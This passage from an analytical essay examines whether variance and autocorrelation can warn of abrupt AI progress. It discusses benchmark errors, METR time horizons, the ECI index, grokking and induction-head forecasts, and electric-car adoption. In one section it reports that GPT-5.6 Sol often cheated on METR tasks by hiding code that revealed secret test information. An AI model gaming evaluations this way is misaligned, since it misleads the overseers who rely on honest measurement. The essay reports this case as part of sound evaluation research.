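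Variance and autocorrelation can both give the expected early warning when models have merely got better at a test. Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems and scores rise from 5% to 48%. If the real fluctuations at 48% have the same standard deviation as the sampling error, 7.1 points, then the same fluctuations in ability at 5% would have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, against a sampling error of 3.1. As scores rise, the share of the variance that comes from real fluctuations therefore grows from 16% to 50%, the observed autocorrelation rises from 0.11 to 0.33, and the total variance rises almost ninefold.

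### Satellite records from several instruments

Climate scientists have met a similar problem in records that combine data from several satellites. Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, studied a vegetation record covering 1987 to 2017. Teams that merge such records generally calibrate them to keep averages and long-term trends consistent, but this does not guarantee that the fluctuations are comparable.

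To isolate the effect, Smith and colleagues simulated vegetation with a constant recovery rate. They added a different amount of noise for each of five satellites, combined the readings much as the real record does, and repeated this 1,000 times. Variance and autocorrelation changed as satellites entered and left the combined record, even though the simulated vegetation's stability had not changed.

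In the simulation, a noisier sensor raised the variance and lowered the autocorrelation, while averaging more sensors did the reverse. The global medians of the two statistics also moved in opposite directions in the real record, and much of their pattern over time matched the simulation. Some of the apparent change in the world's vegetation may therefore be due to changes in which satellites were in orbit.

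The bias was worst when Smith and colleagues calculated the statistics for each location and then combined the results. This largely cancelled out differences between locations but not the effect of changing sensors, which affected every location at once. At individual locations, the two statistics mostly rose and fell together, and Smith and colleagues consider those estimates reliable as long as sensor noise is moderate. They found no safe way to correct the problem globally and prefer records from a single sensor where these exist.

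In a second vegetation record, which keeps the highest reading from each two-week period, the number of overlapping satellites strongly affected both early-warning statistics. The frontier series, which also keeps only the highest values, is similarly sensitive to the number of competing models.

### Corrected problems and different harnesses

Benchmarks change more abruptly than satellite records. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, which by itself raises the sampling variance at a given score by 16%. Converting an old score to the new scale requires knowing which problems the model solved.

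Faulty tests limited the scores that models could earn on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing bugs in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly would score about 84%, unless its solutions happened to match what the faulty tests expected. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass even a faulty test.

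As models approach a benchmark's ceiling, their scores bunch together and the variance falls, which would make a loss of stability hard to see. If developers then switched to a new test with more room for improvement, the variance would rise again for reasons unrelated to stability.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that are all solvable by people. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. With the standard harness, Astra improved on Claude Opus 5's July score of 30.2% by 32.5 points, less than the 37-point difference between the two harnesses.

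The foundation sensibly treats 62.7% as the comparable figure, but even careful organisations revise their results. The March version of its ARC-AGI-3 paper listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best model, with 0.37%, while the April revision listed Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. The difference is only 0.13 percentage points, but it changed which model a frontier series would include.

### METR's time horizon

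METR's time horizon has no upper limit of 100%, but it is still calculated from success rates. METR gives each model about 230 tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs for a task. The horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%.

In March 2026, METR removed a penalty from its curve-fitting method. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that the penalty made the curves slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models, so the correction changed the shape of the series as well as its level.

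The choice of tasks matters more. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours using all tasks, but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks whose text and solutions are public. Almost all of the drop comes from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the difference equals about three months of progress.

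METR also tried a hypothetical version of Opus 4.6 that passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. It was strictly better than the real one, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* uses measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and estimates for the rest. METR calculates that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

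*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimated how this uncertainty affects the horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, while accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes neither the growth rate nor the early-warning statistics, because it disappears when the analyst takes logarithms and removes the trend. Errors that differ between models or grow over time distort these statistics.

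Measurement error grows near the upper end of METR's suite. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.8 times as wide as a factor-of-two interval, so the variance of the measurement error would be more than three times as large. One should expect variance to rise at the end of the series when a test is running out of hard tasks.

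Adding tasks has the opposite effect. When METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Such an improvement can raise the observed autocorrelation. The improvement did not last long. METR already described the larger suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026.

### Three values for one model

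METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a scoring rule can matter. The model often cheated, for example by hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard rule, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40.
- Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
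- Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours.

METR does not regard any of these estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as robust. The lowest, 11.3 hours, and the highest, 270 hours, differ by a factor of about 24, equivalent to 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The choice of scoring rule also affects whether the model belongs in a frontier series. Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol sets a record only under the higher estimate.

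A single value like this can dominate the statistics. In a window of nine models whose horizons otherwise scatter by a factor of about 1.4, one value 24 times too high would raise the variance about tenfold. It would also lower the autocorrelation, because the neighbouring values do not share the error.

### An uneven scale of difficulty

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans do not add equal difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a flexible curve. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

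A small fluctuation in ability therefore has a large effect on a model's horizon in that range and a smaller effect beyond it. In METR's figures from January 2026, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes. Between early 2023 and early 2025, then, the frontier passed through most of the flat range. The variance of the measured horizons should have fallen afterwards, even if the fluctuations in ability stayed the same size.

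METR has since changed the test again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful.

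Longer tasks should make the strongest models easier to tell apart. But human judgement also introduces error, which may differ in size from the error in automatic scoring. METR changed its tasks or its fitting three times in the 20 months after it released the original data in March 2025, counting the January expansion and the March correction.

### Combining benchmarks in one index

A defender of early-warning statistics could reply that the ECI solves these problems by combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method behind it, which predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

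score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The version in the paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model, and left out models with three scores or fewer.

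The curve accounts for the compression of scores near 0% and 100%, and averaging across tests reduces errors that are independent between them. With seven equally informative tests, the variance of such errors would fall to about a seventh of its value for a single test.

But the number of benchmarks averaged varies between models. If the real fluctuations have the same variance as the error of a single benchmark, and φ is again 0.67, the observed autocorrelation would be 0.54 with four benchmarks per model and 0.61 with ten. If developers started reporting more results for each new model, the index's autocorrelation would rise, much as the vegetation record's did when more satellites contributed to the average.

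Averaging also does little to reduce errors that several tests share. Many of the scores come from outside sources that run different models with different supporting software. Developers also specialise. For example, Claude models do better than the method predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, so a Claude model's capability score depends partly on how many coding tests the index includes. If one developer sets several records in a row, the same error can carry over between records and raise the autocorrelation instead of lowering it.

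An analyst who knew the size of the measurement error could correct for it by dividing the observed autocorrelation by the share of the variance that is not due to that error. The error bars in the *Rosetta Stone* paper are not suitable for this. They show how far a model's capability has to shift before the overall misfit grows by 5%, which measures how sensitive the fit is, not how much the estimate would vary with a new sample of problems.

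The index's capability scores also account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon among the models that have both. However, both measures have risen steeply for years, and a shared trend is enough to produce such a high percentage, so we can infer little from it about the residuals.

### When past scores change

Because the program estimates everything together, new data can change the scores of old models. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 an ECI score of 142.3 in one published table and 142.7 in a later one. A change of 0.4 points hardly affects the trend, but it is a third of the typical scatter around the trend and could add or remove some of the narrowest records.

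The most recent scores are probably the least settled, and according to the theory they should also contain most of the warning signal. The *Rosetta Stone* paper notes that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The method then tends to overestimate the difficulty of these tests, and its estimates are much less certain. As stronger models are released, the estimated difficulty should fall, which could change the scores of models that took those tests.

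An analyst could build the record from the scores Epoch AI published when each model came out, but that would combine many editions of the index, like a record assembled from many satellites. Using only the latest edition avoids this, but newer models have probably taken fewer tests than older ones. If so, the measurement error grows towards the end of the series.

Even estimates of the trend shift when new models enter such an index. In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal research that used the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document gave 1.7. METR explained that its own estimate included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic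 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both figures support the conclusion that progress sped up, but a measure of how quickly deviations from the trend fade would be far more sensitive to changes of this size.

### Keeping the test fixed

The advice to prefer a single instrument also applies to AI. An evaluator could freeze one benchmark's problems, harness and scoring rules, and run every new model on it. This would keep the instrument constant, but the time series would be short. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 5% to saturation in 14 months, enough time for about nine records at one every seven weeks. ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to 62.7% in six months. Scores on a benchmark that models master this quickly also cross the whole scale, so the false signals that arise in the middle are at their strongest.

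An easier precaution, suggested by Du Plessis and colleagues, is to repeat the analysis on each reasonable version of the data set and report how much the results differ. They point out that calibration, smoothing and other processing can all change variance and autocorrelation before the analysis begins. For AI, this would mean repeating the analysis on several editions of the ECI, and on METR's time horizons with and without the public tasks and under each rule for handling cheating.

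An alarm in only some versions would probably be a measurement artifact. An alarm in all of them would deserve more attention, but it would still be weak evidence, because the versions share most of their scores and a benchmark passing through the middle of its scale would affect them all.

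## Denser data from training runs and from many models at once

A new record on the frontier series comes about every seven weeks, but other measurements of AI systems are plentiful. A single training run has thousands of steps, and a researcher can examine the model at any of them, repeat the run from a different random starting point (a new "seed") and change the settings. Researchers can also compare many models at a single moment instead of following one series over time. Using these measurements is the best answer to the shortage of data, and researchers have tried parts of this approach. However, the measurements describe one model, or the current set of models, rather than the progress of the field.

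### Grokking

Much of the work on sudden changes during training studies grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly. Power and others described it in 2022 in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such a network can memorise its training data in a few hundred steps but need thousands to generalise. In between, it answers every training question correctly, so the usual training measurements look the same whether it is about to grok or never will.

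Grokking looks like tipping, but early-warning theory may not apply to it. The theory assumes an outside driver that moves slowly towards a threshold, whereas the settings in a typical grokking run stay fixed. A slowly changing property of the network, such as the overall size of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), could be treated as the driver instead. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on networks that learn to recognise handwritten digits. In ordinary runs, the size of the weights gave advance warning of grokking. But when an intervention held the weights at a size at which ordinary runs never generalise, the median warning time fell to zero.

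### Curvature and spectral entropy

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal based on how much the order of training updates matters. Xu updates the network on two random batches of training examples, A and then B, then returns it to its earlier state and updates it on B and then A. If the error surface is locally flat, the order makes no difference. The "commutator defect" is the distance between the two results, divided by the product of the sizes of the two updates. Xu counts a signal when the defect exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum.

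In one task, networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Of 13 runs across five learning rates (the size of each training update), 12 grokked, and the signal came first in 11 of them. In another task, networks tracked how deeply parentheses were nested. Of 16 runs, 15 grokked, all after the signal. The defect also seems to contribute to grokking, since disturbances that increased it sped up grokking by about 32% in the first task and 50% in the second.

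Only two of these 29 runs failed to grok, which is far too few to measure how often the signal appears with no change to follow. Its timing is also hard to use. In slow runs the signal came 90% to 97% of the way ahead of grokking, so it appeared within the first tenth of training. For the command task, Xu fits the formula

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18

which gives about 970 steps of warning for a run that groks after 1,700 steps. For the slowest run, which grokked after about 115,000 steps, it gives about 140,000, longer than the run itself. The fit describes the general pattern well, but nobody could turn a signal into a date with it in the slow runs.

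Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions. If p_k is the share of the variance in direction k and there are d directions, the spectral entropy is

−Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d

This measure equals 1 when the activity is spread evenly across directions and 0 when all of it lies along one direction. In all ten seeds on modular arithmetic, it fell below 0.609 before the network generalised, an average of 1,020 steps earlier. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

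Truong and colleagues also used the entropy to forecast the time left until grokking. Their fit explained about 54% of the variance in the remaining time. The average forecast came 12,370 steps ahead, with a 95% interval of 6,000 steps either way, so a typical forecast would place grokking about 6,000 to 18,000 steps away.

For a different task, combining permutations of five objects, the critical level was 0.655 instead of 0.609, so a forecaster would have to watch a network grok a new task before knowing what level to look for. In a simpler type of network, the entropy collapsed but grokking never followed, so the collapse would have been a false alarm.

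Both signals describe the structure of the network or its error surface. They don't measure how quickly a disturbance fades, so neither is a sign of critical slowing down. If anything, the commutator defect moves in the opposite direction, because it rises with curvature, while critical slowing down occurs when curvature falls. Hennick and Corlouer propose a "heat capacity" that may be the closest equivalent to rising variance in this literature, since in physics heat capacity reflects the size of energy fluctuations. Howe points out that their work reports no lead time or false-alarm rate.

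### Forecasts of induction heads

Howe's own forecasts rely on knowing how a particular ability works. An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" appears again, the induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace" coming next. It depends on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which gives each position in the text access to the word before it. Earlier research showed that the previous-token head forms first, so its formation might be an early sign that an induction head will form.

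Howe trained 30 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. In 15 further runs, induction could not arise. Ten of these used text without repetition, which gave the networks nothing to learn induction from, and five used networks with only one layer, which cannot form induction heads.

The 30 networks acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The alarm went off when the previous-token head reached a set strength, a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run. The order of the alarms closely matched the order of the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training error matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened. For 15 networks held back from the calibration, the forecast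 intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the true time in every case.

Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs. It succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. It raised no false alarms in the 15 blocked runs or in three more that accompanied the wider network.

Howe then showed that this clean record depended on the choice of language. In the original language, the previous-token head helps a network only when the text repeats itself. Howe built a second kind of language in which the previous word helps with prediction even without repetition. With this language, the previous-token head formed in all ten blocked runs, and each gave a false alarm. When the alarm also required a slight improvement in copying at the same moment, the false alarms disappeared and the median warning in the successful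 runs was 1,900 steps.

The fixed gap of 975 steps also failed when the settings changed. Halving either the learning rate or the number of examples in each batch more than doubled the gap. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the way, about 84%, so Howe switched to a forecast of between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. This worked in all five new runs, but it is a much looser prediction. Its upper limit is 1.23 times its lower limit, while the slowest of the original 30 networks took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. The forecast is therefore more useful for new settings than for settings where someone has already seen a few runs, because it would tell them little they didn't know.

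Howe also studied 466 grokking runs and reports the failures along with the successes. In one group of arithmetic tasks, no method could keep false alarms down to 5%, because blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before they generalised. A spectral measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it had mostly detected the experimenter's interventions and failed on fresh runs. This is a reason to be cautious about spectral entropy too, until someone tests it on many blocked runs.

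These results cover a single ability in small models trained on one graphics card, but they are the best evidence that a sudden gain during training can be forecast. The forecast used a precursor specific to the underlying mechanism, not a rise in variance or autocorrelation.

### Grokking as escape by chance

A sudden change during training may also have no useful precursor. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a grokking network stays in a stable but inferior state until randomness in the choice of examples for each update knocks it out. This kind of transition is called noise-induced tipping.

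Ersoy and Wiesner worked with very simple networks that had two features to learn. A penalty on large weights creates a separate stable state for each number of features learned. Networks with random starting weights reached the best state in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). When they started a network in the state with only one feature learned, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second. If chance causes the escape, the logarithm of the waiting time should rise linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, because small batches and high learning rates make training noisier. When they varied the learning rate, a straight line explained 99.1% of the variation in the logarithm of the waiting time.

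If this account is right, dense measurements do not help. The bowl keeps its shape during the wait, so nothing makes variance and autocorrelation rise. The wait also has almost no memory, meaning that a network stuck for 5,000 epochs is no closer to escaping than one that has just arrived. With an average wait of 5,500 epochs, about a tenth of networks would escape within 580 epochs and another tenth would still be stuck after 12,700. One could forecast the average wait from the settings, but not when a particular network would escape. A researcher who looked back from an escape might still find rising statistics in the final few steps, but treating them as a warning would be the prosecutor's fallacy again.

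The same equations also contain an ordinary fold, where a network loses a feature as the penalty on large weights slowly rises. The state with the extra feature eventually disappears, while the state without it survives at any penalty. Critical slowing down should therefore appear as a network approaches the loss of a feature, but a network trapped in the state without the feature can gain it only by chance. A clean test of early-warning statistics in machine learning would be to raise the penalty slowly in many copies of a network and disturb the weights along the way to see how fast they recover. This would take little compute.

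Escape by chance does not seem to explain induction heads. If the whole wait were memoryless, the slowest of 30 networks would typically take at least a hundred times as long as the fastest, but in Howe's runs it took 1.31 times as long. If escape were by chance, smaller batches should also shorten the wait by adding noise, but Howe found that they lengthened the gap between precursor and ability. The gradual fall in spectral entropy is also hard to reconcile with a network that makes no progress until it escapes.

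Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms that look alike. Their evidence comes mostly from linear networks with 170 parameters, and they cite other researchers who found no barrier. We therefore need to know the mechanism behind a sudden gain before deciding whether a record without warning signals is reassuring.

### Many units at one moment

The other way to get dense data is to compare many units at once. Suppose a forest has 100 separate patches, all under the same slowly worsening drought. Each patch fluctuates around its own stable state with variance σ²/2α. An ecologist could estimate this variance by following one patch for a long time, or by measuring all 100 patches today and calculating the variance between them. The second method needs no rolling window or detrending, so it reflects current stability instead of an average over the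 past.

It would also need only about 50 independent units at each of two moments to detect a doubling of the variance, at the error rates used earlier for the frontier series.

Clarke and colleagues compared spatial and temporal statistics in a simulated ring of ten points, in which each point approaches a fold and coupling tends to smooth out differences between neighbours. Without coupling, the spatial statistics did better than the temporal ones at every driver speed and kept some skill at a time-scale ratio near 1. They also gave fewer false alarms when the driver was moving away from the threshold. But they lost all skill once the correlation length, the distance over which points fluctuate together, was about as large as the whole ring, because there were no longer separate parts to compare. Neither approach worked when the coupling was strong and the driver was fast.

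A simple version of the model shows why coupling is so damaging. Suppose each unit returns to the stable state at rate α and is also drawn towards the average of the others at rate c. A difference between units then fades at the combined rate α + c, and the variance between units is

σ² / 2(α + c)

As α goes to zero, the variance between units approaches σ²/2c instead of growing without limit. If α and c are equal at first, halving α raises this variance by 33% instead of doubling it, and at the threshold it has only doubled. Only the average of all the units still slows down fully, and detecting that requires a long record of the average.

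### How independent AI models are

The ECI covers many models, but their release dates span several years. Fewer models are available at any one time, and they are far from independent.

Models are coupled, in the sense of the equation above, when a developer trains one model on the outputs of another (distillation) or adopts a rival's published method. If rivals catch up in about four months, c is around 3 per year. Catching up served earlier as a stand-in for recovery, but across models it hides the signal, because it draws models towards each other wherever the group as a whole is going. If the recovery time is also four months, α and c are equal, as in the example, and the variance between models would at most double on the way to the threshold.

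Shared chips and shared training data can also make spatial statistics misleading. A chip shortage that delays every developer equally changes the average but not the differences between models, so spatial statistics would miss it. If some developers have larger stockpiles, the shortage increases those differences for reasons unrelated to stability.

Models can also change at the same time without influencing each other. Howe examined five sets of checkpoints (saved stages of training) from Pythia, a public family of language models. The models ranged from 70 million to 410 million parameters but shared their main training settings, and all five acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens of text, to the nearest available checkpoint. A common cause like this doesn't compromise spatial variance as long as each model has its own random fluctuations, but it means the five models provide only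 one independent observation of when a change occurs.

Even if AI models fluctuate independently, most of the spread between them comes from differences between their developers. Clarke and colleagues assume that all units have the same stable state and face the same driver, but AI developers have very different budgets and aims. Suppose half the models sit 4 ECI points above the average and half sit 4 points below, in line with the average gap between the best closed and open models. If each model also fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the total variance is 17.4, and doubling the variance of the fluctuations raises it by only 8%. An analyst could first subtract each developer's usual position, but estimating it takes a time series for each developer, and those series are shorter than the frontier series.

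Repeated training runs of a single recipe come closest to what the spatial method requires, because they share a driver and a stable state but have independent random seeds. Researchers can train 30 copies of a small network, but Howe observes that frontier developers have only one run of each model.

### The market for electric cars

Early-warning statistics have also been applied to a technological change with much better data than AI progress. Global Tipping Points (2023), a survey of tipping points in nature and society, uses them to study the switch from combustion engines to electric cars, based on sales figures for both. It treats the dominance of combustion cars as a stable state that is maintained by the habits of buyers and manufacturers and loses resilience before the market switches. The survey proposes measuring this resilience either by how quickly the market returns to that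 state after a known shock or by long-term changes in autocorrelation. Since the shift is welcome, it treats the signals as signs of opportunity.

A later sales study by Mercure and others looked at the market share of combustion cars. According to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026), it found early-warning signals in Europe and China just before the pandemic. Electric car sales have since grown rapidly, doubling every 1.3 years in the European Union and every year in China. Choosing markets after they have shifted leaves the result open to the prosecutor's fallacy.

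In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) used a denser record from Auto Trader, a British website that mostly lists second-hand cars. For each day from the start of 2018 to July 2023, they calculated the share of advert views that went to electric cars. They then removed the trend and computed autocorrelation and variance in a two-year window. Both rose, with Kendall's tau values of 0.76 and 0.89 respectively, and both results were statistically significant by their test.

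Five events also caused brief jumps in interest, and Boulton and colleagues measured how many days the share took to fall 75% of the way back. This return time grew more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022. In the price bands from £10,000 to £20,000, interest seemed to shift permanently around December 2022, after both statistics had risen.

This case comes far closer to meeting the two assumptions than AI progress does. The record has about 2,000 daily measurements of the same quantity, and interest recovers in days while the market changes over years. The findings are still open to doubt, for reasons reviewers raised before publication.

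Lennart Baumgärtner, a referee of the paper by Boulton and colleagues, objected to its significance test, which compared the data with shuffled versions. Boulton and colleagues replied that they shuffled the data to remove its memory and see what trends could arise by chance. Baumgärtner has the better argument, because even a stable market has memory.

He also noted that one jump in interest affects every two-year window that includes it. This is a serious problem because windows that end before February 2020 contain none of the jumps from the five events, while one that ends in late June 2022 contains four. That alone would raise the variance. Boulton and colleagues acknowledge the influence of the jumps and report that the increases remain after heavier filtering.

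Another weakness is that the return times may have lengthened because the disturbances themselves lasted longer. The first two events were government announcements about banning new petrol cars, while the last three were a fuel shortage and two rises in fuel prices. An announcement is news for a few days, but high prices can last for weeks.

The other referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch of the whole market from a handful of such episodes. He added that a social system can tip overnight, with no slow approach, if governments announce a ban. Boulton and colleagues agreed that this was possible and softened their claims. They also had outside evidence that the shift could happen, since Norway's market had already switched. No other field of AI research has gone through an abrupt shift that could provide similar evidence.

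The study measured what buyers looked at, not the range or speed of the cars. The equivalent for AI would be a daily record of how people divide their work between AI systems and older methods. Companies that sell AI services probably hold such data, which might reveal a coming shift in how people use AI. Such a shift is different from a threshold in what AI systems can do.

### From one run to the field

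Warnings during a training run could be valuable in themselves. If an ability were going to appear at the end of a 90-day run and the alarm came 84% of the way through, the developer would have about two weeks to prepare tests or stop the run. The method requires a known precursor, though, and most abilities that worry people have none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. The method also requires blocked runs to measure false alarms. Howe thinks developers could produce these at any scale in principle, but each would use computing power on a model designed to fail.

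No one has shown that such warnings can also predict an abrupt change in AI progress across the field. If each new model acquires hundreds of abilities at different times, overall progress can be smooth even though every ability arrives abruptly. Conversely, AI systems might become good enough at research to sustain their own acceleration through many gradual improvements, none of which would trigger a warning during training. The drivers of progress also differ, since a training run advances through training steps under fixed settings, while the field advances through larger budgets and new methods.

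Comparing current models requires a similar leap. Clarke and colleagues can infer a common threshold from the spread between units because their units are copies of one system. AI models, however, compete with and learn from each other, so a threshold in the field's progress might lie in those interactions, where no individual model's score would reveal it.

One could look for a link between training runs and AI progress by measuring the same internal quantity, such as how quickly training recovers from a bad batch of data, in every new generation of models and checking whether that quantity changes before progress does. Each measurement could be very precise because it would use thousands of training steps, but the series would still have only one point per generation.
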